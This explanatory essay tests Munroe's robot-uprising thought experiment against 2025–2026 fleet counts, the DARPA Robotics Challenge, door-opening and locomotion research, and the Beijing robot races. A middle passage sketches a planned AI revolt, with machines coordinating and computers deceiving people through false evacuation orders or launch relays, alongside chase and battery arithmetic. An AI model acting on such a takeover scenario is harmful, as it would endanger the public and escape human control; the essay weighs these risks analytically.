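Driverless taxis can find their way through a city with nobody inside. There were about 8,000 worldwide in 2025, in around 20 cities, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles*. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,000 to 4,500 by October 2026. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

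Tesla had registered 1,302 driverless taxis in Texas by 11 November, although a registered car may not be in service. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found that 573 of them were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Munroe expected drivers to wrestle their cars back onto the road, but a passenger in a Cybercab could not do this.

The four fleets total roughly 10,000 vehicles, not counting those of Baidu, whose taxi service covers 30 cities in China and abroad. That is a small number worldwide, but the taxis are concentrated in a few places. Texas, with about 32 million people, had 2,599 Tesla and Waymo taxis on its register, or about 80 per million residents. Munroe's claim that an empty car could not find anyone is false for these vehicles. The other protections he described remain, because a taxi still cannot follow someone indoors.

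**Drones** are the hardest machines to count. Armies rarely publish their stocks, hobbyists do not always register their machines, and each exploding drone that hits a target reduces the total. Russia and Ukraine build millions of small drones each year. Many of today's armed drones are small enough for a soldier to carry, unlike the large aircraft with missiles that Munroe pictured sitting in hangars. In Ukraine, these small drones are used to hunt people who are on foot.

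Part of his argument still holds, because small drones have short flight times and soldiers usually attach the battery and explosive shortly before launch. In a sudden revolt with no human help, most drones would therefore stay in their crates. But the claim that drones are too few to matter is now much weaker, and a hangar door no longer offers much protection.

The table compares the machines that can move, using a world population of about 8.3 billion. The figures for consumer robots, service robots and cars cover only one year's sales, so the numbers in use are higher.

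| Type of machine | Count | Per million people | Munroe's dismissal today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 (IFR) | 4,100 | Holds, because most are small and stay on the floor |
| Cars that can steer under supervision | About 40 million sold in 2025, estimated from Dnews | 4,800 | Weaker, because they can sense the road and turn the wheel |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 (IFR) | 30 | Not in his inventory |
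| Humanoid robots | About 54,000 shipped from January 2025 to September 2026 (IT之家 and Counterpoint Research) | 6 to 7 | Holds mainly because there are so few |
| Driverless taxis | About 10,000 in 2026, without Baidu's | 1 | Fails outdoors |
| Drones | No reliable total | 120 for every million drones | Weaker, because armies now have so many |

Apart from cars, which are both numerous and heavy, the most common machines in the table are not the most dangerous. A city of a million people would have thousands of new household robots but, on average, only six or seven humanoids.

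### Blind attackers and a changing inventory

Munroe limited the question to existing machines, which turned a vague question into one that people can check. Readers don't have to predict future inventions or settle whether a machine can be malevolent. If they doubt the result, they can look up how many machines of each type exist, what they can reach and how long they can run. They can also see which machine is responsible when the answer changes.

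But this result applies only to the machines of 2012. Munroe's dismissal of parked cars was reasonable then, but it is wrong for a driverless taxi in 2026. Goldman Sachs expects the world's fleet of driverless taxis to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to about 1 million in 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*. That would be about 120 for every million people worldwide, and more in cities, where the taxis are concentrated.

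Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoid robots to be shipped in 2030, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Humanoids may also become more worrying attackers if more of them are built to lift crates rather than dance. Counterpoint Research expects logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72 per cent of the humanoids installed in 2027.

Such forecasts are open to doubt. In *They're coming for our bodies*, Shah (2026) argues that the humanoid project will fail and that employers do not need humanoids to fill a supposed shortage of workers. She also mentions a mathematical model in which self-reproducing, general-purpose robots outnumber people by 2083. How fast factories could build robots is disputed, and depends partly on whether robots can do the building.

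Munroe's second rule causes a more serious problem because his attackers do not plan. They start immediately, wherever they are and whatever the time of day. His figure of ten million moving cars is a year-round average that includes the middle of the night. A planned attack could wait for rush hour, when far more people are on the road, or for a day when soldiers had already armed their drones.

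Blind machines also cannot help one another. Munroe considered each type separately, so a drone stayed behind a hangar door even if a robot beside it could open the door. His factory arms attacked people by assembling either too many things or too few, but a planner could use an arm to make spare parts for other machines. A driverless taxi could return to its charger instead of running until its battery was empty. Existing machines could do all of this if they were better used.

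Munroe also applied the rule inconsistently. In his nuclear case, the computers know what to tell the people with the keys. If phones could deceive people equally well, they could send false evacuation orders or direct drivers onto a flooded road, which would do more harm than falling on someone's toes. Munroe dismissed phones because they can do little physical harm by themselves, but the same is true of the computers that relay a launch order.

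A planner this capable would be unrealistic in the other direction. METR found that current AI models are still comparatively weak at strategy and stealth, and most of the machines in the inventory do not run on such models. A sudden revolt by today's machines would probably be less clumsy than Munroe's but much clumsier than one led by a competent planner.

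## The 2015 DARPA contest and the advice to shut the door

At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, 23 teams tried to get robots through a door. Three years earlier, Munroe had imagined robots being stopped by a doorknob and a rubber threshold. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, started the contest because of the Fukushima accident, where radiation kept people out of the reactor buildings and robots could do little of the work. It wanted robots that could use doors, stairs and tools made for people while a human supervised them from a distance over a poor connection.

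Each team had two runs of up to an hour, and the better one counted. The robots carried their own batteries and had no safety line. The official account in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (edited by Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) lists eight tasks worth one point each. The times below are for the winning robot, DRC-HUBO, whose run IEEE Spectrum followed.

| Task | What the robot had to do | DRC-HUBO's time |
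|---|---|---|
| Drive | Steer a small open vehicle around two barriers | Just over 1 minute |
| Egress | Get out of the vehicle | Under 4 minutes |
| Door | Open a door and go through it | Under 2 minutes |
| Valve | Turn a wheel through a full circle | About 3 minutes |
| Wall | Cut a 20-centimetre circle out of plasterboard with a power tool | About 11 minutes |
| Surprise | Move a plug from one socket to another | 13½ minutes |
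| Rubble | Cross debris or tilted blocks | Under 5 minutes |
| Stairs | Climb four steps | Under 7 minutes |

DRC-HUBO, from the South Korean university KAIST, scored all eight points in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won $2 million. Two American teams also scored eight, in about 50 and 55 minutes. In informal tests beforehand, an unathletic person had finished the course in about two minutes.

The winning robot, which was 170 centimetres tall and weighed 80 kilograms, walked as little as possible. Jun Ho Oh, who led the team, thought two-legged walking was still so unstable that a single error could be catastrophic, so he put wheels on the robot's knees. It knelt and rolled through most of the course, including the doorway. Other robots fell 26 times in the official runs, and only one, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got up without human help. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, said the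 crowd groaned in sympathy when robots fell (Pellerin, 2015, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*).

### How much the people did

The operators could not see the course directly, and they did not steer every movement. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and concluded that no robot was either fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous, even within a single task. Typically an operator looked at camera images and a laser scan and marked the valve or the door handle. Many teams' software then worked out the object's exact position. The software also planned the footsteps and kept the robot balanced, and the operator could correct the plan. No team could name a valve and leave the robot to find and turn it.

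DARPA tried to reward autonomy by degrading the connection between robots and operators. For the tasks just beyond the door, camera images arrived in one-second bursts with gaps of up to 30 seconds, though a very slow link stayed open throughout. The gaps shrank during the run and ended after about 45 minutes. But Boston Engineering (2022), whose team studied the operators, found little correlation between autonomy and success. Practice mattered more, and well-trained teams that simulated a movement before carrying it out were more than 2.5 times as successful at the tasks as those that did not.

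Atkeson and his co-authors, who had competed with an Atlas robot built by Boston Dynamics, came to believe that the operators were responsible for both the good performances and many of the failures. Operators on each of the top six teams made at least one major error that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Robots in revolt would avoid those errors, but in 2015 they would also have lacked the operators' help with tasks such as finding a door handle.

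### Counting the doors

Eleven days after the finals, Nick Dalton published *In the event of robot apocalypse, just wait for a system crash* (2015), which offered footage of the contest as a cure for worrying about superintelligent machines. Scientific American reprinted the essay with the advice to enter a room and close the door. Dalton ended by saying that shutting the door "seems to be very effective at keeping robots out".

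Some of the essay's facts are wrong. The winner, DRC-HUBO, completed all eight tasks, not eight of nine as stated in the essay. At least five teams got out of the car, rather than only three. Two of them, NimbRo Rescue and RoboSimian, scored seven points without attempting the stairs, so they must have completed every other task.

The scores also count against the advice to shut the door. A robot could earn at most two points before it reached the door, one for driving and one for getting out of the vehicle. Sixteen of the 23 teams, about 70 per cent, scored three or more, so their robots must have got through the door. The robots of the two teams that scored two points may have got through as well.

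Far more people saw the robots fall than read the scores. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of the falls drew 1.4 million views in its first month, and Atkeson and colleagues complain that such videos left the public thinking that robots are slow, fall down and can't do much. Anyone who judged the contest by that compilation would have expected the door to stop nearly all the robots.

The door was an easy one, though. It was unlocked and swung away from the robot, and the doorway was about 85 centimetres wide with no threshold to trip over. DARPA had fitted a lever that released the latch whether the robot pushed it up or down, although MIT Technology Review wrote of advanced robots foiled by a doorknob. The teams knew what kind of handle to expect and had practised on it.

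A robot needs less force and dexterity to turn a lever than a round knob. Suppose a latch needs a turning force of 1 newton-metre. A robot can supply this by pressing on a 10-centimetre lever with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, even with a closed fist. A round knob 5 centimetres across has nothing to press on, so the robot has to squeeze it and rely on friction. If the friction is half as strong as the squeeze, two opposing fingers must each press with 40 newtons, without slipping, while the wrist turns. Getting through DARPA's door was therefore weaker evidence that a robot could turn a doorknob than that it could turn a lever.

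### Why walking through a door is hard

Dalton's explanation of the falls is better than his advice. He describes two mistakes people make about machines. They assume that a machine that does something hard for us can easily do what is easy for us, and that a machine that can do one thing can do many, because people can. Multiplying 82 by 17 takes most people some effort, while a computer gets 1,394 at once, but this speed does not help it pick up a drill.

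This is Moravec's paradox, though Dalton does not use the name. Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Like Dalton, he explained this by evolution, arguing that abstract reasoning feels like work because it evolved so recently. A more practical difference is that a multiplication problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a robot has to push a door to find out how heavy it is.

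Balance makes this worse, because pushing the door also pushes the robot. In the simplest model, the robot is a weight of mass *m* on top of a light stick of height *h*. To come to rest without falling, it must be able to press on the ground at the point

*x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*) + *Fh*/(*mg*)

Here *x* is the point directly below the weight, *v* is the weight's drift speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *F* is a steady sideways push from outside. For an 80-kilogram robot with its weight 0.9 metres up, a drift of 0.3 metres a second moves the point by 9 centimetres. A push of 80 newtons from a sticking door moves it by another 9. If both act in the same direction, the point is 18 centimetres from *x*. That is probably beyond the robot's toes, in which case it must step or fall.

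Atkeson's team built an alarm on this principle. Its software estimated the outside forces, tracked the point, and froze the robot when the point strayed too far. Once, the Atlas had nearly pushed itself over while drilling, and the pause gave the operator time to rescue it. At the rehearsal, the same robot was stepping sideways through the door when the padded cage around its head caught on the frame. The controller detected the force and kept both feet on the ground. The team argues that roboticists had spent too much effort on helping robots recover from a shove and too little on keeping them from toppling themselves.

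Steadying yourself against a wall makes balancing easier, but for the DARPA robots such contact made the calculation harder. Each new point of contact changes which movements are possible and which forces the controller has to work out. If the software switches abruptly from one set of equations to another, its commands to the motors can jump and make the robot shake. The only robots to use this kind of support were a few that leaned on the car while getting out. Atkeson and colleagues observe that even drunk people have the sense to steady themselves, but no robot held the stair rail, put a hand on a wall or grabbed the door frame.

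A sense of touch would have helped the robots, but most of their surface had none. Atkeson's group wanted sensitive skin over the whole body so that a robot could tell whether it had made a mistake or been bumped. The two often call for opposite responses. Without that information, small surprises caused serious problems. One team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell, and KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

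The contest also gives some support to Dalton's other suggestion, which was to wait for the machines to crash. The Atlas robot that Atkeson's team used ran for hours or at most days between failures, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time.

Moravec's paradox is a record of which tasks engineers found hard, not a law, and they have since found ways to do some of them. People can also make Dalton's first mistake in reverse, by watching a robot fall over and concluding that AI cannot be dangerous at anything, but the computers that relay launch orders in Munroe's nuclear case don't need to walk.

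### The version with doorknobs, stairs and batteries

In 2019 the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave a similar reassurance in their book *Rebooting AI*. According to getAbstract's summary, they dismissed the fear of superintelligent robots conquering humanity as fantasy because robots could not even turn doorknobs or climb stairs, and their batteries needed recharging. The claim about stairs was too strong, since at least three robots had climbed DARPA's steps four years earlier.

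Marcus and Davis's underlying objection is that AI cannot be trusted with anything its programmers did not anticipate. They argue that people who see a machine succeed once or twice wrongly assume it will always succeed. A robot cook that makes a perfect crème brûlée nine times out of ten is no use if it sets fire to the kitchen on the tenth. A robot also needs to know where it is, what is happening around it, and what is likely to happen next, and they thought software that only recognised objects would not provide this.

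This is a convincing argument against buying a robot cook, but a less convincing reason to feel safe behind a door, because an attacker can fail several times and still get in. If a robot has a probability *p* of opening the door on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails nine times out of ten would still have a 65 per cent chance of getting in within ten attempts. In 2015 many robots would not have had ten attempts, because a single fall would have stopped them. The safety of a closed door therefore depends less on how often robots fail than on whether they can get up and try again.

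### Doors before and after the contest

Robots were opening doors in real use before DARPA held its finals. According to Brooks, in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, the remote-controlled PackBots that iRobot sent to Fukushima in 2011 opened doors with a large rotary handle as well as simpler ones. Operators gave detailed instructions for each handle. The robots ran on tracks, so falling was much less of a problem than it was for a humanoid. They could also right themselves after tumbling down a slope, and retrace their path if they lost contact. So in 2011 a closed door was no protection against a robot with a patient operator, but it was still unclear how much of the operator's job software could take over.

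According to explain xkcd's *Robots*, the Boston Dynamics video of February 2018, in which one four-legged robot held a door for another, had more than four million views on its first day. A reader pointed out on that page that the door handle was again a lever. In a second video that month, a man tried to stop the robot by pushing its arm away with a hockey stick and pulling it back by a tether, but it still got through the door. Boston Dynamics explained that a person had driven the robot up to the door and pointed its hand at the handle, and that the robot had done the rest by itself.

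By the end of 2025 a humanoid could do this from camera images. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained the control program entirely in simulation, in three stages:

1. A "teacher" program learned to open simulated doors by trial and error. It had information that a real robot would lack, such as the exact state of the door.
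2. A "student" program learned to copy the teacher using only what the robot's camera would see.
3. The student practised by trial and error as well, because a robot that cannot see everything sometimes has to act differently from one that can.

The researchers varied the appearance and physical behaviour of the simulated doors so widely that real ones would fall within the range. The program then opened several types of real door without further training. It was up to 31.7 per cent faster than human operators who steered the robot through the same low-level controller, though a person using their own hand would be much faster than either. The robots at the DARPA finals relied on a human operator to understand the door, but this program outperformed human operators without needing one.

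Dalton's advice is therefore less reliable now for ordinary doors. Most robots on sale don't run this program, and many have no arms. But because the skill is now software, a maker can copy it to every robot with a suitable body.

### Locked doors

A closed door stops a robot only if the robot can't find the handle, work it or keep its balance, and training can improve these abilities. A locked door also stops a robot that can do all of this perfectly, just as it stops most people. To get past the lock, the robot needs a key, enough force, a suitable tool, or someone to let it in.

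Spenko and his co-editors write that the robots in the 2015 DARPA contest had shortcomings that would keep them out of real disasters, including a common inability to exert substantial force. This weakness need not be permanent, since machines much stronger than people are common. But strong robots are usually heavy, and a legged robot that throws itself at a door has to withstand the rebound.

A robot with a saw and enough time might be able to cut through a wall instead of opening the door, since many interior walls are made of plasterboard. By the same reasoning as for the car, at least five teams completed the contest's wall task, which involved cutting a hole in plasterboard about 13 millimetres thick. However, the hole was small, DARPA had left the tools charged on a shelf, and the task defeated more teams than any other. Someone who controls the building's computers may also be able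 to open an electronic lock without sending a robot.

For a person facing one of today's humanoids, then, locking the door is much better advice than shutting it.

### Stairs and rough ground

Stairs were once an even better refuge from robots than doors. The PackBots at Fukushima in 2011 could not climb the steep ones, though later that year the roboticist Satoshi Tadokoro sent in other machines that could. Four years later, DRC-HUBO climbed DARPA's four steps, each about 18 centimetres high, backwards so that its knees did not block the camera's view of its feet and its shins did not hit the steps. It turned its upper body 180 degrees to see where it was going.

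For the rubble task, teams could choose between loose debris and a field of concrete blocks tilted at 13 degrees. Robots with wheels or tracks ploughed through the debris. The two-legged robots that got that far took the blocks, which surprised Atkeson's team because designers had promoted tracks and four legs as better for rough ground. Overall, uneven or soft terrain was difficult or impossible for the robots.

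The method later used to train a humanoid to open doors had already worked for walking outdoors. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation to combine sensor measurements of the ground ahead with feedback from its legs. If snow or tall grass made the measurements unreliable, the robot could rely on the feedback from its legs. It completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human walkers.

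Two-legged robots followed. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024), Zhuang, Yao and Zhao trained one to jump onto platforms 42 centimetres high, more than twice the height of DARPA's steps, and to leap across gaps of 80 centimetres. The robot used its own cameras and chose its movements without a person planning each one. Specialists achieved these results with machines they know well, and a robot bought for a trade fair may do much worse. But some legged robots can now climb a flight of stairs.

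Loose ground is harder for a robot than a high step. Atkeson and colleagues explain that on gravel, sand or real rubble, a robot has to make a foothold rather than just find one. It presses the material down until it will bear weight, and can tell whether this has worked only by standing on it. A person would therefore have a better chance of escaping across a slope of loose rock than up a flight of stairs.

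### Hands, and the danger of a fall

Rodney Brooks doubts that the current approach will produce robots with skilful hands. In his September 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he criticised companies such as Tesla and Figure for trying to teach dexterity mainly by showing their software videos of people at work. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. In an experiment Brooks described, a person took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after researchers numbed their fingertips, although their eyesight and muscles were unaffected.

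Brooks also argued that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record those signals in a form that preserved what people perceive. For speech, they could build on a century of telephone engineering. Touch has no comparable tradition, so collecting more data will not help if it is the wrong kind.

One response is to give robots a sense of touch. In October 2025 Figure announced a robot with fingertip sensors that, according to the company, could detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paper clip or two. Such sensors make it possible to collect the data that Brooks said was missing, but they don't make a robot dexterous on their own, because the software still has to learn how to use the signals.

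Another reply to Brooks is that some tasks need less touch than people use for them, as the door-opening humanoid suggests. It managed handles and swinging doors with only camera images and readings from its own joints. Brooks could fairly answer that pushing a lever is much easier than threading a needle, but for someone hiding in a room, what matters is whether the robot can open the door. Fine dexterity matters more to whether robots could repair one another and keep a factory running. If Brooks is right, his argument therefore gives sceptics a stronger case that robots couldn't maintain themselves than that people could escape them.

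His essay also gives a reason to be wary of taking comfort in robots' falls. A walking humanoid uses a lot of energy to constantly correct its balance. If it trips, the leg it moves to catch itself may swing hard into someone nearby. The falling body is also dangerous. When an 80-kilogram robot like DRC-HUBO topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases 80 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 550 joules. That is as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball releases when dropped from 8 metres, though only part of the robot's energy would go into the person underneath.

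Brooks pointed out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and he said the energy also increases eightfold. In a simple topple, the mass also falls twice as far, so the energy is sixteen times as great. Videos of people standing happily next to small humanoids are therefore weak evidence that full-sized ones are safe.

Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from any full-sized walking robot, and he did not expect regulators to allow such robots to share a space with people until someone designed a safer way for them to walk. People can easily keep that distance in a car park, but many of the kitchens and corridors where makers hope their robots will work are less than three metres wide.

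## The Beijing robot races: can a person outrun or outlast a humanoid?

At the DARPA finals in 2015, the best robot took 44 minutes to complete a course that an unathletic person had finished in about two minutes. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon (21.1 km) in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds a month earlier. The robot's run bears on two premises of the walk-away argument: that robots are too slow to catch a person, and that they soon run out of power.

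### Two half-marathons

Beijing E-Town, a technology district in the south-east of the city, held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Only six of the 21 robots finished, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, an average of 7.9 kilometres an hour. Smithsonian Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half Marathon* reported that the human runners had 3 hours and 10 minutes to finish, and that the fastest man took 1 hour and 2 minutes.

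Tiangong Ultra's team changed its battery three times, and the robot fell once. According to Asia Times, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer blamed the fall on a battery failure and said other teams had needed to change robots several times. The rules allowed this, with a ten-minute penalty for each replacement. People steered all the robots by remote control, according to The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026).

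A year later 105 teams took part. Lightning, a 169-centimetre model from the Chinese phone maker Honor, took the first three places, all without remote control. A remote-controlled Lightning was faster, at 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 to encourage autonomy, which raised its time to almost 58 minutes. X-Humanoid's robot more than halved its time from the year before and, according to People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026), ran without human guidance.

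Reliability improved much less than speed. The winner's speed more than tripled, but only 47 teams finished, according to Fong (2026), in *Robot half-marathon marks era of embodied AI*. That is 45 per cent of the entrants, up from 29 per cent in 2025. Most teams still failed to finish, though a chase would usually be much shorter than a half-marathon.

### What the organisers made easier

The course had slopes of up to 8 per cent, narrow stretches and turns of nearly 90 degrees, and it climbed a total of 100 metres, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). But the teams knew the route in advance. The Beijing government (2025) had promised each team an assistant to help with course mapping and communications, and had planned to separate the robots from the human runners with barriers or planted strips. Robots started at least 30 seconds apart to prevent collisions.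 A judge in a golf cart followed each one and recorded battery changes and penalties, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026).

Only about 40 per cent of the robots ran autonomously, and even those followed a route they had already mapped. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who trains two-legged robots, compares this to an early self-driving car that could follow a lane. He would have been more interested to see a robot navigate a crowded market in an unfamiliar place, which no robot in Beijing attempted.

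People also rescued robots that got into trouble. Some tripped over kerbs, gave off smoke as they overheated, or veered off course when a buggy passed. The fastest remote-controlled Lightning ran into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and helpers stood it back up. BGR attributes this crash to the winner, but The Straits Times, which had a reporter at the race, identifies the robot by its number. The rules allowed people to help autonomous robots in only four kinds of situation. Teams could change batteries at fixed stations.

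Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that the race was "just a stupid publicity stunt". Like Dalton, he thinks that people wrongly infer general competence from a single performance. He said the robots had run on a mapped course with support crews and had not shown that they could run safely among people.

The robot's dependence on a map could help someone running away from it, because the person can leave the course. Its inability to run safely is not reassuring, because a hostile robot would not need to run safely.

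### Sprints, and the trouble with stopping

Robots from the same companies competed again in August 2026 at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. On 25 August a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds (Associated Press in ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). The next day a Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). The winning time at the first Games, a year earlier, was 21.50 seconds (OhMyGeek!, *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros*, 2026).

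X-Humanoid's robots also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds and 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, both at about 38 kilometres an hour. No person can hold a 400-metre pace for 1,500 metres, so a human sprinter who kept ahead of such a robot for the first few seconds would soon lose the lead.

The sprinting robots were much worse at stopping than at running. The one that ran 8.86 seconds hit a padded barrier beyond the finish and fell. Sparks flew from its waist, and OhMyGeek! reports a small fire in its torso. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that the robots collapsed one by one after the final and that helpers carried some away on stretchers. Dennis Hong, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the speed a significant milestone. But he thought the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recognise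 unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

A person could take advantage of this by turning sharply. A runner's tightest turn has a radius of *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the runner's speed and *a* is the greatest sideways acceleration their grip allows. If *a* is 5 metres per second squared, a robot sprinting at 11.3 metres a second needs a radius of about 25 metres, while a jogger moving at 2.8 metres a second needs only about 1.5. The robot could slow down to make the turn, so dodging would gain the jogger only seconds.

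A robot that cannot stop is also dangerous to anyone in its way. Bolt, a 75-kilogram humanoid from the company MirrorMe, can reach 11 metres a second. At that speed it has about 4,500 joules of kinetic energy, roughly eight times what an 80-kilogram robot releases by toppling over.

### Motors, cooling and learned control

Fern attributes the improvement between the two half-marathons to ordinary engineering and investment rather than a scientific advance. Much of the engineering dealt with heat. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the force produces about four times as much heat.

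Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors were already good enough for short runs but that cooling limited robots over longer distances. Honor used a liquid cooling system adapted from its phones. Teams combined liquid and air cooling to lower joint temperatures from 70–80 degrees Celsius to about 60, according to People's Daily. The cool morning, at about 10 degrees, probably helped too.

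The shape of the robots mattered too. A running robot loses energy each time a foot hits the ground, but less if the foot and shin are light. Ding notes that the fastest robots had very large motors at the hips and knees, light lower legs, and arms just big enough to help with balance. An Honor engineer also credited Lightning's 95-centimetre legs, which make up more than half its height. This body is good for running but not for much else. Lightning could knock over someone it caught, but it might have trouble holding on to them.

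The third ingredient was reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial-and-error training that taught a humanoid to open doors. X-Humanoid's tens of thousands of simulated robots ran for a combined 27,300 hours, or just over three years, and training took more than 100,000 rounds.

The same method had already enabled Cassie, a two-legged robot that Fern helped to build, to run 5 kilometres outdoors in 2021. Jonathan Hurst, another of Cassie's creators, said that perhaps six people in robotics understood at the time what this meant. Teams around the world now do the same thing much more cheaply, so other companies could probably build fast robots if they wanted to.

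### A jogger with a kilometre's start

A robot running at 25.1 kilometres an hour, the half-marathon winner's average speed, would take just under four minutes to catch a jogger who had a 1-kilometre head start and was moving at 10 kilometres an hour. The robot covers 6.97 metres a second and the jogger 2.78, so the gap shrinks by 4.19 metres a second and closes after about 239 seconds. By then the robot would have run 1.7 kilometres and the jogger about 660 metres.

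The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The person always has a start of 1 kilometre.

| Chase | Time until the robot catches up | Distance the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jogger; robot at the 2026 winner's average speed | Just under 4 minutes | 1.7 km |
| The same, but the robot loses a minute to a fall | About 5 minutes 40 seconds | 1.9 km |
| The same without a fall, on ground that halves both speeds | About 8 minutes | 1.7 km |
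| Jogger; robot at Tiangong's pace over 1,500 metres | About 2 minutes | 1.4 km |
| Kiplimo at his record pace; robot at the 2026 winner's average speed | About 20 minutes | 8.3 km |
| Jogger; robot at 12 km/h | 30 minutes | 6 km |
| Jogger; robot at 8 km/h | Never | – |

**A fall** delays the robot in catching the jogger by about 1 minute and 40 seconds for every minute the robot is down, because the jogger keeps moving. This assumes that the robot gets up again. In Beijing, people lifted the fallen robots, and a robot in revolt could not count on such help. The need for help is not a permanent obstacle, though, since Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP got up by itself in 2015.

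**Broken ground** helps the jogger escape only if it slows the robot much more than the person. A jogger who can keep up 10 kilometres an hour gets away only if the robot loses more than 60 per cent of its speed. That is unlikely on a road with potholes but quite possible on loose rock or in a wood with fallen branches, where the robot might also fall.

**Losing sight of the jogger** would probably be the robot's biggest problem. The robot would take 143 seconds to reach the place where the jogger started. By then the jogger could be anywhere within about 400 metres of that place, an area of half a square kilometre. If the jogger kept going, the area would be four times as large after another 143 seconds. Buildings and fences would limit the jogger's routes but also provide places to hide. The Beijing races didn't test how well a robot could search, because every robot knew where it was going.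 A flying machine that could see the jogger from above would make the jogger much easier to find.

**An ordinary humanoid** would be much slower than Lightning. Even Tiangong Ultra, which X-Humanoid had prepared for racing, had a top speed of 12 kilometres an hour in April 2025, according to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025). At that speed it would take half an hour to catch the jogger, who could by then be in a car or a locked building. The robot Tesla planned in 2021, with a top speed of 8 kilometres an hour, would never catch the jogger.

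Zhao Mingguo, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, told reporters that comparisons between robots and people did not deserve too much attention, since cars were already faster than people. He is right about open roads, where a car could catch the jogger sooner than any humanoid. A fast humanoid adds danger mainly where cars cannot go, such as on footpaths, on stairs and inside buildings, and these places are also the least like the Beijing racecourse.

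Even the fastest people therefore could not escape the best racing humanoids on clear, familiar ground. The premise that robots are too slow to catch people is still reasonable for a fit adult who meets a humanoid designed for a shop or a warehouse, but not for anyone who cannot run.

### How far a battery reaches

A flat battery could end the chase early. In 2025 Tiangong Ultra used four batteries over the half-marathon, so each averaged about 5.3 kilometres. In 2026 one team changed its robot's battery only once, so each averaged about 10.5 kilometres. Either distance would be enough to catch the jogger in the first example.

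More generally, if a robot can travel a distance *R* on one charge, it catches a person only if their head start is no greater than

*R*(1 − *p*/*r*)

where *p* is the person's speed and *r* is the robot's. With the 2025 winner's average speed and a battery that lasts 5.3 kilometres, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour would need a start of about 1.9 kilometres to outlast it. If the robot ran at the 2026 winner's speed with the same range, a jogger would need a start of about 3.2 kilometres.

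Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in DonanımHaber's *İnsansı robotların katı hal batarya talebi ciddi ölçüde artacak*. Unitree's H1 has a 0.864-kilowatt-hour battery and lasts less than four hours even standing still. Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and lasts about two hours while moving, so it would cover about 10 kilometres if it walked at 5 kilometres an hour. A few humanoids with solid-state batteries, which store more energy for their weight, now last more than four hours.

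By these figures, an H1 standing outside a locked door would run out of power the same afternoon, but it could last much longer if it sat down, switched off its motors and left only a simple sensor running. A battery the size of the H1's could supply 5 watts for a week, so for a person waiting inside, silence would be weak evidence that the robot could no longer move.

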